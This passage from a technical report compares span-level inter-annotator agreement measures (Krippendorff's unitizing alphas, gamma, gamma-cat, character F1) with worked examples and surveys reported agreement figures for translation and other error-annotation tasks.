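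Unlike character F1 and IoU, U-alpha falls when one annotator splits a span that another leaves whole. If one annotator marks 20–40 as a single error and another marks its two halves as separate errors of the same kind, U-alpha is 0.33, because each half overlaps a span twice its length.

U-alpha's treatment of chance is harder to defend. It calculates expected disagreement as if the two spans always touched or overlapped. In a long text, two people who each mark 20 characters at random will nearly always mark spans that don't touch. If they use the same label, each lone span counts as a disagreement of 40, so the observed disagreement is 40. The expected disagreement is (400 + 400) / 40 = 20, which makes U-alpha −1, though random marking should score about 0. U-alpha is 0 when the observed disagreement equals that of two spans that touch or overlap at a random offset, which is a much stricter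 standard than random marking.

### u-alpha, its binary form and cu-alpha

The u-alpha coefficients add up the lengths of text on which the two annotators' labels match or differ, counting blank as a label, rather than comparing span with span. The 76 characters in Krippendorff's example divide as follows.

| What the annotators did | Characters |
|---|---|
| Both left the text blank | 20 |
| Both marked it, with the same label | 20 |
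| Both marked it, with different labels | 10 |
| Only one marked it | 26 |

The labels differ on 36 of the 76 characters, so observed disagreement is 0.474. For the expected disagreement, pool the characters from both annotators, 152 in all, and pair each one with every other. Leave out pairs of characters from the same span, since a span can't match itself by chance. This leaves 22,010 ordered pairs, of which 15,870 have different labels, so the expected disagreement is 0.721 and

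u-alpha = 1 − 0.474 / 0.721 = 0.343

U-alpha treats a span as a whole only in leaving out pairs within the same span. Counting those pairs too would give ordinary alpha over characters, which is 0.315 here. Krippendorff acknowledges that the observed part of u-alpha ignores where one span stops and the next begins, so u-alpha is a perfect 1 for the split spans at 20–40.

Binary u-alpha ignores the labels and measures only whether the annotators marked the same text. They disagree on 26 of the 76 characters, so the observed disagreement is 0.342. The disagreement expected by chance is 0.516, which gives a binary u-alpha of 0.337. For the two random annotators who each mark 20 characters in a text of 1,000, binary u-alpha is about −0.02, close to the zero that random marking should give.

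Binary u-alpha behaves almost exactly like character-level kappa. For A and B, binary u-alpha is 0.22 and kappa is 0.21, and both approach the pair's character F1 as the blank text grows. Anyone who already reports character-level kappa for two annotators will therefore learn little from adding binary u-alpha.

cu-alpha uses only the 30 characters that both annotators marked. They gave different labels to 10 of these, a third. The expected share is 0.617, so cu-alpha is 0.459. This is the figure to report if one wants to know whether people agree on an error's type once they agree that something is wrong. It still depends on position, however. Mathet objects that if annotators place the boundary between two neighbouring errors slightly differently, cu-alpha counts the strip in between as a disagreement about labels.

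### Severity as an ordered scale

Unlike error types, severity levels have an order, and the alphas can account for this through δ². On an interval scale, where the steps between levels are equal, δ² is the squared difference between the two levels.

Suppose the labels 1 to 5 in Krippendorff's example are levels of severity. The spans with labels 1 and 3 now have a δ² of 4, so their difference rises from 23 to 18 + 4 × 5 = 38. U-alpha still rises from 0.488 to 0.616, because expected disagreement grows more (from 15.24 to 28.11) than observed disagreement (from 7.8 to 10.8). Random pairing would often put a 1 against a 4 or a 5, and the annotators never disagreed by that much.

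The effect on cu-alpha is larger, a rise from 0.459 to 0.744, because cu-alpha depends only on labels. Deciding that the labels form a scale can thus change the result for the same annotations from poor agreement to fairly good agreement. The decision is legitimate if the labels do form a scale, but a paper should report it.

| | Labels ignored | Labels as categories | Labels as an interval scale |
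|---|---|---|---|
| U-alpha | 0.515 | 0.488 | 0.616 |
| u-alpha | 0.337 (binary) | 0.343 | not available |
| cu-alpha | not applicable | 0.459 | 0.744 |

The middle row has no interval version because blank text has no place on a scale of severity.

MQM and ESA usually have only two severity levels. With two levels, cu-alpha is the same whether one treats severity as a category or as a scale, because the single squared difference appears in both Do and De and cancels out. It doesn't cancel in U-alpha, which adds label differences to differences in position. For A and B, U-alpha is −0.04 if minor is 1 and major is 2, but 0.12 if major is 5, even though the annotations are the same. With two levels, it is therefore safer to treat severity as a category when computing U-alpha.

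### Overlapping spans

The current coefficients require that each annotator's own spans don't overlap, whereas the 2004 version allowed overlap if the spans had different labels. The software that computes the current coefficients does not load data in which an annotator's spans overlap, according to its manual, *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016).

This is a serious restriction for error annotation, because a reviewer may mark a whole sentence as awkward and one word inside it as a mistranslation. To use the current coefficients, someone has to delete one of the marks, cut the sentence into pieces, or compute a separate alpha for each type of error. Separate alphas are the least destructive choice, but they don't show which types the annotators confuse.

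Krippendorff's later *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* describes coefficients for a commercial text-analysis program in which one passage can have labels from several independent sets. Error type and severity would be two such sets. The coefficients' names have changed again, so the symbol for the binary measure of marked against blank text now includes a "c".

According to the manual, the program treats the end of the last span as the end of the text unless the user enters the text's length. A and B's text would then end at character 80 instead of 100, and their binary u-alpha would drop from 0.22 to 0.16. The drop could be much larger for texts with long error-free endings.

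### Which alpha does a paper report?

Papers often report "Krippendorff's alpha" on spans without specifying which coefficient was used. The choice makes a large difference for A and B.

| Coefficient | Severity ignored | Severity as two categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 coefficient, as extended in 2004 | 0.23 | −0.68 |
| U-alpha (2014) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| u-alpha (2014) | 0.22 (binary) | 0.04 |
| cu-alpha (2014) | not applicable | 0.00 |

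The older coefficient gives −0.68 because it handles each severity separately. It never compares A's major error with B's minor one, so it counts both as unmatched spans. U-alpha compares the two spans and counts their overlap as agreement. The zero for cu-alpha means very little because it rests on one overlap of ten characters. With only three spans, none of these figures would be worth publishing, but they show that two papers reporting "alpha" for spans can have measured quite different things.

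A citation doesn't always show which coefficient a paper used. For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), two law students marked passages in ten tax opinions as rules, analysis, conclusions, background facts or procedural history. The paper cites Krippendorff's 1995 article for its alpha, but it describes a table of matching and differing labels weighted by length, which is how the later u-alpha works. It applies this method to each label separately, with results from 0.45 for procedural history to 0.88 for background facts.

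Software packages also differ in which version of the coefficient they compute. The DKPro library of Meyer and colleagues computes the 1995 coefficient and its 2004 extension, while the program in Mathet's manual computes the current family. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a general guide, recommends gamma in its discussion of unitizing and doesn't mention the unitizing alphas there. A paper that reports a unitizing alpha should name the coefficient, the treatment of labels and the software.

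### How high is high enough?

Content analysts conventionally rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. The program in Mathet's manual offers both numbers as targets. It resamples the annotations many times to estimate a confidence interval for alpha and the probability that alpha falls short of the target. For Krippendorff's example, the 95% interval for u-alpha runs from 0.251 to 0.532, which is entirely below 0.667.

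By these standards, only one of the five labels in the legal dataset, background facts (0.88), is reliable. Conclusions (0.72) fall in the tentative band, and rules (0.61), analysis (0.57) and procedural history (0.45) fall below it. Brena and colleagues describe agreement as high for the first two labels and moderate for the other three.

The cut-offs come from studies in which people sort texts into categories, and nobody has shown that they suit error spans. Mathet notes that attempts to agree on a scale for interpreting kappa have failed, and James says that the usual thresholds are not universally accepted. With spans, researchers also have to decide which coefficient must meet the cut-off. In Krippendorff's example, only cu-alpha on an interval scale meets the 0.667 cut-off, yet he says the example wouldn't be acceptable by any standard.

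A high alpha is also weak evidence that labels are reproducible if the annotators didn't work independently. In his text for ATLAS.ti, Krippendorff requires that coders follow the same written instructions and don't discuss the task. If they settle doubtful cases by consensus, or have had long training that nobody wrote down, agreement goes up but other people may still be unable to reproduce the labels. Annotation projects often include training rounds in which annotators compare their marks. By Krippendorff's standard, only marks made separately after those rounds should count, and a paper should describe the training well enough for others to repeat it.

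Combining different texts can also raise alpha above a cut-off. Mathet gives an example of two pages with equal numbers of items, two possible labels and 90% raw agreement on each page. Chance-corrected agreement is 0.80 on the page where annotators use the labels equally and 0.44 on the page where they use them in a 10-to-90 split. For the two pages together it is 0.76. The items in his example are fixed, but u-alpha also estimates chance from pooled labels, so the same thing can happen when a dataset mixes nearly clean translations with very bad ones. Reporting alpha separately for texts with few errors and texts with many would reveal the problem.

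## The view that spans must be matched before they are compared: the gamma measure

Character F1 and u-alpha can both score A and B without anyone deciding whether 20–40 and 30–50 mark the same error. Mathet and colleagues think this decision has to come first, because annotators who miss each other's errors disagree more seriously than annotators who differ over the edges and severity of the same error. Gamma therefore pairs up the annotators' spans and adds up the differences within each pair, plus a penalty for every unpaired span.

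### Why matching and measuring go together

Matching two spans requires some measure of how different they are, and measuring the annotators' disagreement requires a matching. Mathet and colleagues avoid this circularity by computing the total disagreement under every possible matching and keeping the matching with the lowest total, which becomes the observed disagreement.

The search has to cover the whole text, because the best match for one span depends on the others. Suppose A marks 20–40 and B marks 8–28 and 30–50, all with the same label. A's span fits 30–50 slightly better. But if A has also marked 42–62, pairing 20–40 with 30–50 leaves two spans without a good match, while pairing 20–40 with 8–28 and 42–62 with 30–50 gives all four a close match. A program that matched spans one at a time, closest pair first, would choose the worse pairing.

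They also allow a match between spans that share no text. In their example, one annotator marks "Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)" as a company name, another marks only "Microsoft Corporation", and a third marks only "(MSFT)". The last two annotators mean the same company, but their marks count as unrelated under every score based on shared characters.

Researchers matched spans before gamma was introduced. The slot error rate, from work on recognizing names in text, pairs spans and gives a wrong boundary a penalty of 0.5, no matter how far off it is. When Mathet and colleagues simulated annotators whose boundaries were only slightly off, agreement on this measure fell at once to 0.5. Gamma's penalty grows with the size of the misplacement.

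### The cost of a match

The position difference between two spans is

((gap between starts + gap between ends) / (sum of the two lengths))²

For A's 20–40 and B's 30–50, this is ((10 + 10) / (20 + 20))² = 0.25. Dividing by the lengths makes a boundary difference of three characters matter more for a word than for a paragraph. Squaring makes small differences count very little and large ones count heavily.

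For any two overlapping spans, this formula equals (1 − F1)², where F1 is the character F1 of that pair alone. A and B's overlapping spans have an F1 of 0.5, which gives 0.25 again. A pair with an F1 of 0.9 has a position difference of only 0.01, so gamma penalizes small boundary mismatches much less than character F1 does. The position difference is exactly 1 when two spans touch without overlapping, and greater than 1 when there is a gap between them.

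The label difference comes from a table in which the analyst gives each pair of labels a distance from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). For the running example, let the distance between major and minor be 0.5. Mathet and colleagues add the position and label differences with equal weight, so the total difference between A's first span and B's is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

A span with no partner gets a penalty of 1, whatever its length. Two matched spans that coincide exactly but have completely different labels get the same penalty. Leaving two spans unmatched gives a total penalty of 2, so with two annotators the program will match them if the penalty for matching them is less than 2 and neither has a better partner.

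### Finding the cheapest matching

There are too many matchings to try one by one. If n annotators each mark p spans, there are (p!)ⁿ⁻¹ ways to match every span, or over 3.6 million for two annotators with ten spans each. Mathet and colleagues first discard any match with a higher penalty than leaving its spans unmatched, which removed about 90% of the candidates in their tests. They then choose among the rest by linear programming, a standard kind of optimization for which fast software exists. Each candidate match gets a variable that is 1 if the matching uses it and 0 if not, each span must belong to exactly one chosen match, and the software minimizes the total penalty. With three annotators and 100 spans each, this took less than a second on a laptop.

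The disorder is the total cost divided by the mean number of spans per annotator. A marked two spans and B marked one, so the mean is 1.5. There are three ways to match the spans.

| Matching | Total cost | Disorder |
|---|---|---|
| A's 20–40 with B's 30–50; A's 70–80 alone | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 | 1.17 |
| No matches | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2.00 |
| A's 70–80 with B's 30–50; A's 20–40 alone | 5.44 + 1 = 6.44 | 4.30 |

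The first matching has the lowest disorder, so the observed disorder is 1.17. With more than two annotators, a match can contain one span from each, and its dissimilarity is the average over all pairs of annotators.

### Chance

Gamma has the same form as the alphas:

gamma = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

No simple formula gives the expected disorder, because each random set of marks needs its own search for the matching with the least disorder, so Mathet and colleagues estimate it by simulation. For a single text, they take an annotator's real marks, cut the text at a random point and swap the two parts. The marks keep their lengths, labels and most of the gaps between them, but they now line up with other annotators' marks only by chance.

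If the same annotators have marked several texts, the simulation can instead compare one annotator's marks on one text with another's marks on a different text. Eight texts with three annotators each provide 1,512 such combinations. Mathet and colleagues prefer this method because an estimate of chance agreement from a single text can be misleading. Suppose annotators use positive, negative and neutral equally often across a corpus, but one text contains nothing negative. Estimated from that text alone, chance agreement on labels would be 0.5 instead of 0.33, as if the annotators had known in advance that they wouldn't need the third label. The drawback is that a text's gamma then depends partly on which other texts are in the dataset.

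By default, the software draws enough samples to bring the expected disorder within 2% of its true value with 95% confidence. One example needed only 16 samples. Repeated runs can therefore give slightly different values of gamma, so the second decimal place in a published value means little.

For A and B, the disorder cannot exceed 2, because leaving everything unmatched is always an option. Gamma is therefore at most 1 − 1.17/2 = 0.42. We can get an actual value by treating the text as a loop, holding A's marks still and sliding B's span to every position. The average disorder over these positions is about 1.30, which makes gamma about 0.10.

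If the same marks were in a text of 1,000 characters, random spans would seldom land near each other, so expected disorder would rise to about 1.93 and gamma to 0.40. One objection to character-level kappa is that blank text inflates it. Blank text also raises gamma, but only because it makes chance matches rarer.

### Gamma against the alphas

Mathet and colleagues compared gamma with the 2013 versions of u-alpha and cu-alpha. In one case, two annotators mark the same three spans. When their labels also match, u-alpha is 1. When their labels for each span are neighbouring categories, such as 8 and 9, u-alpha falls to −0.34, which is worse than chance. Gamma counts only the three small label differences as disagreement.

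In another case, two annotators use different labels throughout. When their 100-character spans are offset by 20 characters, u-alpha is 0.107. When the spans coincide exactly, it falls to −0.287, even though the annotators now agree better on position and no worse on labels. It falls because u-alpha squares the length of each stretch where the annotators disagree. An offset pair of spans has stretches of 80, 20 and 20 characters, which add 80² + 20² + 20² = 7,200 to the disagreement, while a pair in the same place adds 100² = 10,000.

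Squaring lengths also distorts how u-alpha counts missed errors. In the 2013 u-alpha, a missed 10-character span adds 100 to the disagreement, while two missed one-character spans add 2 in total. Gamma adds 1 for the long span and 2 for the short pair. If one annotator leaves a 20-character stretch blank, u-alpha adds 400 when the other marks it as one error but 100 when the other marks it as four errors of equal length. Gamma adds 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

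Not all of these results apply to the current alphas, because Krippendorff withdrew the 2013 version and replaced it in 2014. The new u-alpha adds up plain lengths. The offset pair now counts as 120 mismatched characters and the coinciding pair as 100, so the two pairs are in the right order. A missed stretch of 20 characters adds the same amount however many errors it contains.

The complaint about labels is still partly valid. The new u-alpha treats labels as plain categories whenever the text contains blanks, so the annotators who were always one step apart could score no more than 0.5. U-alpha, the span-by-span coefficient, accepts a scale. If the six spans are equally long and the labels count as numbers, it gives these annotators 0.91. The fall from 1 to −0.34 came from a measure that its inventor has since abandoned, so it is not a reason to avoid the alphas today.

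Gamma still has one advantage over the current alphas, because it allows an annotator's own spans to overlap. If two annotators both marked the same sentence and the same word inside it, an alpha that didn't match spans first would compare one annotator's sentence with the other's word and count a disagreement.

Mathet and colleagues also ran simulations with a program that damages a set of reference annotations by a chosen amount, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (random). At each level it produced 40 artificial sets of annotations. Gamma fell steadily from about 1 to about 0 for most kinds of damage. The 2013 u-alpha sometimes rose as the damage increased, and it stayed at 1 however many spans the program split. When only labels varied, gamma and cu-alpha were nearly identical. The tests show the 2013 u-alpha's faults, but they favor gamma, because its inventors also built the program and designed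 it so that small spans matter as much as large ones. They say this equal weighting isn't right for every task.

### Gamma-cat: agreement on labels alone

A low gamma doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed about positions, missed errors that others marked or chose different labels. In 2017, Mathet therefore published gamma-cat, which estimates how well the annotators would have agreed on labels if someone else had placed the spans.

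Gamma-cat uses gamma's matching, ignores unmatched spans and averages the label differences within matched pairs. Mathet calls each match "a bet" because the two annotators may have meant different errors, so he gives doubtful matches less weight. A pair's weight is 1 minus its position difference, with a minimum of 0. A and B's one matched pair gets a weight of 0.75. Two spans that only touch get no weight, even if gamma has matched them. The chance correction comes from a simulation with randomly placed marks, as for gamma.

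Krippendorff's cu-alpha has the same purpose but weights labels by the length of the shared text. Mathet objects to this weighting with an example in which two annotators agree on the label of "Barack Hussein Obama II" and disagree on the label of "Obama". They agree on half of the names but 80% of the words, though both names refer to the same man.

In another of his examples, three annotators mark six spans in total, and gamma-cat is 0.36 while cu-alpha is 0.08. Most of the gap comes from two short spans with the same label, which make up 39% of the weight in gamma-cat and 10% in cu-alpha. This comparison uses the current cu-alpha, so it is better evidence of a real difference between the two measures than the tests against the 2013 versions.

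The two measures also gave different results in simulations where annotators kept the right labels but misplaced the spans. At a damage level of 0.8, gamma-cat was still above 0.9, while cu-alpha had fallen to 0.5. In another simulation, annotators confused three labels but never a fourth. Making the spans with the fourth label four times as long doubled cu-alpha from 0.27 to 0.54 at the highest damage level but did not change gamma-cat.

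Reporting gamma and gamma-cat together helps locate a problem. If gamma is low and gamma-cat is high, the annotators agree on the kinds of errors but not on where the errors are. If gamma-cat is lower than gamma, the label definitions probably need work. A further version, gamma-k, gives a separate score for each label. Gamma-cat can also be high when annotators rarely find the same errors. If one marks 100 errors and the other marks only 50 of them with the same labels, gamma-cat is a perfect 1.

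### How much depends on the analyst's choices

The annotations don't determine how far apart major and minor are. The table shows gamma for A and B under different settings, with B's span moved around the loop as before.

| Distance from major to minor | Weight on position | Observed disorder | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.07 |

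The same marks can score as modest agreement or as slightly worse than chance. The bottom row is realistic because one example in the documentation of pygamma-agreement, a Python package that computes gamma, uses a position weight of 3. The original paper weights position and label equally. Two papers can therefore report different measures as "gamma", and the same is true of "alpha".

The package also lets the analyst set the penalty for an unmatched span, but its formulas multiply the position and label differences by that same penalty. Changing it therefore scales the observed and expected disorder equally and does not change gamma. Gamma depends on the size of the other penalties relative to this one.

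Gamma also depends on how the analyst prepares the annotations. In *ConspirED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025), two annotators marked the shortest passages that expressed any of six traits of conspiratorial thinking. Gamma was 0.49 for the passages alone and 0.57 for passages with their traits, even though including traits gave the annotators a second thing to disagree about. A passage could have several traits, so the version with traits had 3,710 units against 2,798. A likely explanation for the higher score is that passages with several traits were easier to agree on and counted more than once. The chance correction also changes when labels enter the calculation, so subtracting one gamma from the other wouldn't isolate disagreement about labels, as gamma-cat is meant to.

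The annotators in that study also met every week to resolve disagreements and could revise their earlier marks. Neither gamma nor alpha corrects for the effect of this on measured agreement.

Gamma may also match spans too readily. Even when two 20-character spans with the same label are up to 8 characters apart, the penalty for matching them can be smaller than the penalty for leaving them unmatched. This is useful when one annotator marks "Microsoft Corporation" and another marks "(MSFT)". It is less useful for a bad translation, where two annotators who marked different errors in neighbouring phrases could get partial credit for finding the same one. The software lists its matches, so an analyst can read a sample to see how often this happens, which overlap scores and alpha do not allow.

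James notes that many researchers consider boundary edit distance more robust than gamma for comparing how annotators divide conversations, where boundaries are fuzzy. Boundary edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and small shifts needed to turn one annotator's boundaries into another's. It works well when annotators divide a whole text into segments, but less well for error spans, which leave most of the text unmarked.

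Spans can also be matched without gamma. Brena and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one assignment, to pair two annotators' spans so as to maximize total similarity, then computed a soft F1 on the pairs. Like gamma, this method chooses the matching by the quantity being measured and considers all the spans together, so it meets the two main demands of Mathet and colleagues without a simulation. It doesn't correct for chance, and Brena and colleagues report it to complement u-alpha.

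### Texts where an annotator marks nothing

If neither annotator marks anything, gamma is 0 divided by 0. Kasner and colleagues treat gamma as undefined if even one annotator marks nothing, and they leave such texts out of the average. This is a serious gap for error annotation, because as models improve, more of their outputs will have no marks from at least one annotator. Excluding these texts also removes some of the worst disagreements, where one annotator found several errors and the other found none.

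The effect may be visible in their own trials, in which they asked the language model Llama 3.3 to annotate 84 texts and compared the results with their own annotations. When they told the model to reason step by step first, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4. Its F1 fell by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.09, but its gamma fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. A model that averages less than one error per text must leave some texts blank, which lowers F1 but doesn't affect gamma. Kasner and colleagues account for blank texts with a separate score. A paper that reports gamma without such a score should at least state how many texts it skipped.

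### The three families side by side

Some differences between the families appear on A and B, and others appear only with different marks. The first figure in the alpha column is for u-alpha (its binary form in the top row), and the second is for U-alpha.

| | Character F1 | Krippendorff's alphas (2014) | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, ignoring severity | 0.40 | 0.22; −0.11 | 0.26 |
| A and B, major and minor completely different | 0 | 0.04; −0.04 | −0.03 |
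| One annotator marks 20–40 whole, the other in two halves | 1 | 1; 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Charge for a missed error | grows with its length | grows with its length | the same for any length |
| An annotator's own spans overlap | merges them | not allowed | allowed |
| Correction for chance | none | by formula | by simulation |
| One annotator marks nothing | 0 | below 0 (u-alpha) | undefined |

Character F1 and u-alpha both measure how much text is marked, so they suit the question of how much of an answer is false. Neither measures how many separate errors that text contains. U-alpha is the safer choice when errors are dense, but its model of chance is too strict for spans scattered through a long text.

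Of the three measures, gamma is the closest to how a reviewer thinks about errors, as separate things that another reviewer either found or missed. It suits MQM and ESA, where a wrong word can be as serious as a wrong sentence. However, it requires a table of label distances that nobody can verify, can match unrelated errors, and leaves out texts that one annotator considered clean. Free programs exist for both gamma and the alphas, and the download page *Inter Coder Agreement Measures* offers them together. Reporting character F1 and the share of blank texts alongside gamma takes little extra work and covers much of what gamma leaves out.

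## How far annotators agree on error spans and their severity

Annotators who independently mark errors in translations usually agree with an F1 of about 0.3 to 0.5. Figures for other tasks range from 0.11 to 0.88. Much of that range comes from how researchers organized and scored the annotation.

### Three translation datasets with the same scores

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, an Apple study from October 2026, provides the broadest evidence. It applies the same scores to three collections of human marks. The first is MQM data from WMT's 2023 campaign, for English to German and Chinese to English, with three independent rounds of annotation. The second is MQM data on web text several paragraphs long, in 70 language pairs, with two independent rounds by professional annotators. The third is ESA data from WMT's 2025 campaign, in 14 language pairs. In the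 MQM collections, several people shared the work of each round, so the figures describe typical agreement within a pool of annotators.

| F1 between human annotators | WMT23, MQM | Web text, MQM | WMT25, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span overlap (one shared character) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Character overlap | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Span overlap, both say major | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Span overlap, both say minor | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
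| Text has no errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

In the 2023 data, about half of the spans overlapped a span from another round. If the error type also has to match, the score falls to 0.37 for mistranslations, the most common type, and to 0.19 for awkward phrasing. The score is only 0.14 even for spelling errors, which require little subjective judgment.

Agreement was lower on the web text. The web collection covers far more languages and had different annotators and a different interface. The company that ran the annotation hired linguists for rare language pairs when it couldn't find professional graders. Text length doesn't explain the lower agreement, because the English texts in both MQM collections average about 140 words.

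The much higher F1 for ESA than for MQM in the bottom row is poor evidence that ESA annotators are better at agreeing on which translations are clean. F1 for blank texts depends heavily on how many texts the annotators leave blank. Two annotators who each leave a tenth of the texts blank at random will score about 0.10, and two who each leave nearly half blank will score nearly 0.5.

The study also measures agreement on each translation's overall score, using ordinary Krippendorff's alpha on an interval scale. On the 2023 data, alpha was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. On the web text, it reached 0.667 for only a few language pairs, including Russian to English and Chinese to English. Agreement was particularly low for the 32 pairs that don't include English. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, alpha was negative or close to zero. For these two pairs,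 the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round of annotators than with the other, which suggests something went wrong in one of the rounds.

ESA annotators give the overall score themselves, from 0 to 100, and again alpha was below 0.667 for nearly every language pair, and remarkably low for English to Maasai. The exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where alpha exceeded 0.90 for every kind of text. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and the guidelines tell annotators to score such a translation zero and mark all of it as an error. The high alpha therefore reflects agreement on an easy question, whether the translation was in the right variety of Arabic. The rule must also raise the overlap scores for this language pair, since two people who mark a whole text agree on every character.

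Riley and colleagues also used WMT23 data, but with a different set of texts and the half-credit rule for severity. They reported lower character F1 between professional translators, about 0.31 to 0.35. If two annotators assign different severities to a fraction d of the characters they both marked, half credit multiplies plain character F1 by (1 − d/2). With d = 0.5, the 0.43 in the table would become 0.32. The two results are therefore compatible, though the severity rule may not explain the whole gap.

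### Summaries, news, images and speech

Crowd workers have produced some of the lowest agreement figures. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowd workers checked short, model-written hotel summaries against the hotels' full descriptions. Two workers marked claims in each summary that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. The F1 between the two workers was 0.28 to 0.34 when any overlap counted, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the error type also had to match.

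Many of these marks were wrong as well as inconsistent. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and experts found no error in slightly over half of a sample of the marked spans. Agreement was higher for hotels with long descriptions, but so was the share of false marks. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a claim as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description. Two workers who did this with the same claim would then have agreed on a false mark.

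The figures for *MisSpans* are much higher. Two language professionals compared fake news stories, sentence by sentence, with the true stories they imitated. On 30 randomly chosen stories, their agreement was 0.70 F1 for exact span matches and 0.85 when any overlap counted. The task is unusually well defined because annotators judge each fake story only against the true one, without using outside knowledge. Before computing these figures, the researchers had also settled disagreements over whether to mark a passage as one long invention or as several altered details. An earlier pair of figures, 0.76 and 0.85, comes from stories the two annotators had already marked and discussed over several rounds.

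In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) studied answers to questions about images. They asked three people per answer, mostly university students, to mark whatever the image didn't support. On answers that a model had preselected as likely to contain errors, average IoU was 0.42, or 0.31 when overlap counted only if annotators also chose the same one of five error types. An average IoU of 0.42 means that average character F1 is between 0.42 and 0.59.

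Under the same guidelines, agreement varied with the language and with the model that wrote the answers. IoU ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 across five models, and from 0.35 for English to 0.43 for Italian and Chinese across four languages. Mickus and colleagues also had people write answers with a deliberate mistake. Annotators agreed more on whether these answers contained an error (an alpha of 0.57) than on whether randomly chosen model answers did (0.41), so tests with planted errors will tend to overstate agreement on real ones.

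For interpreting, the annotated spans cover everything that was said, not only the errors. In Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025), *MockConf*, professional translators divided transcripts of student interpreters' work into spans and labelled each one as, for example, a translation, a paraphrase, a summary or a replacement. Two of them annotated the same recording, which is a small sample for measuring agreement. Kappa for span boundaries was 0.56 in the original speech and 0.57 in the interpreted version. For the labels, it was 0.41 and 0.25 respectively.

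Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts in seven subjects mark errors in long answers to questions from Reddit. They reported an average alpha of 0.36, but this measures the experts' agreement on which of two answers they preferred, not on error spans. About 35% of the experts' marks were phrases, 40% were sentences and 25% were longer than a sentence, so experts could easily disagree about where an error starts and ends.

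### Marks that a second person only checked

Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) report the highest agreement, in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, a set of 4,000 Arabic questions with answers from a language model. Four experts, each responsible for one subject, marked the factual errors. Two research assistants then reviewed the finished records, including the span boundaries. Before the experts settled any disputes, character F1 between expert and reviewer was 0.88 and IoU was 0.83.

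This score isn't comparable with the 0.43 for translations, because the reviewer starts from an expert's marks. Leaving a mark alone counts as agreement, so the score starts at 1 and falls only when the reviewer objects. Two people who start with clean copies agree on an error only if both find it. If the reviewer also overlooks an error that the expert missed, the two count as agreeing that the text is fine.

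The answers are short, about 30 words on average, and each question has a reference answer that an expert had checked, so agreement would probably have been fairly high even without the existing marks. Nobody annotated the answers a second time from scratch, though, so the figure of 0.88 is evidence that the reviewers found the experts' spans acceptable but can't show how often another expert would have marked the same ones.

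### Older studies of translation errors

Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, avoided disagreements about span boundaries by comparing whole sentences. Two annotators, who sometimes discussed difficult sentences, marked errors in English–Croatian translations. Kappa was 0.64 for whether a sentence contained any error and 0.51 for specific error types. A 2014 MQM study, which Klubička and colleagues cite, compared annotators word by word and found a kappa of 0.25 to 0.34. Its annotators often saw the same problem but disagreed about how many words it covered.

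Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, report alphas from 0.44 to 0.88 for error spans in eight translation tasks. Two experts marked errors separately, and then two more corrected their marks. They credit this two-round process for the good agreement, which suggests that the figures include the corrected marks. They cite a 1980 work by Krippendorff for alpha, but he didn't publish his first coefficient for spans until 1995, so it isn't clear which coefficient they used.

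Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced ESA in *Error Span Annotation* and tested it against MQM on WMT23 English-to-German translations. They hired experienced MQM annotators to mark translations that WMT's own annotators had already marked, and about 50% of the errors overlapped.

The table collects these results, with the older studies in the last four rows. It includes two figures from earlier in this report, for English–Russian translations and conspiratorial passages.

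| Task | Source | Annotators | Independent? | Metric | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation errors, three datasets | *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* | MQM and ESA annotators | yes | span-overlap F1; character F1 | 0.36–0.51; 0.28–0.43 |
| English–Russian translation errors | Popov and colleagues | one expert against two others | yes | span-overlap F1 | 0.46 |
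| Errors in hotel summaries | Schmidtová and colleagues | crowd workers | yes | F1, type ignored; type must match | 0.28–0.34; 0.11–0.20 |
| False details in news | *MisSpans* | two professionals | partly; one kind of dispute settled first | exact-span F1; span-overlap F1 | 0.70; 0.85 |
| Unsupported claims about images | Mickus and colleagues | three people, mostly students | yes | IoU, type ignored; type must match | 0.42; 0.31 |
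| Student interpreting | Javorský and colleagues | two translators, one recording | apparently | kappa for boundaries; for labels | 0.56–0.57; 0.25–0.41 |
| Conspiratorial passages | Bates and colleagues | two annotators | no; weekly discussions | gamma | 0.49 |
| Factual errors in Arabic answers | Bekhouche and colleagues | expert and reviewer | no; reviewer saw the marks | character F1; IoU | 0.88; 0.83 |
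| History: English–German translation errors, 2024 | Kocmi and colleagues | two groups of MQM annotators | yes | share of errors that overlap | 50% |
| History: translation errors, eight tasks, 2024 | Yan and colleagues | two experts, then two more | unclear | alpha for spans | 0.44–0.88 |
| History: English–Croatian translation errors, 2018 | Klubička and colleagues | two annotators | partly; some discussion | kappa by sentence, any error; specific types | 0.64; 0.51 |
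| History: translation errors, 2014 | cited by Klubička and colleagues | MQM annotators | not known | kappa by word | 0.25–0.34 |

### Why the figures differ so much

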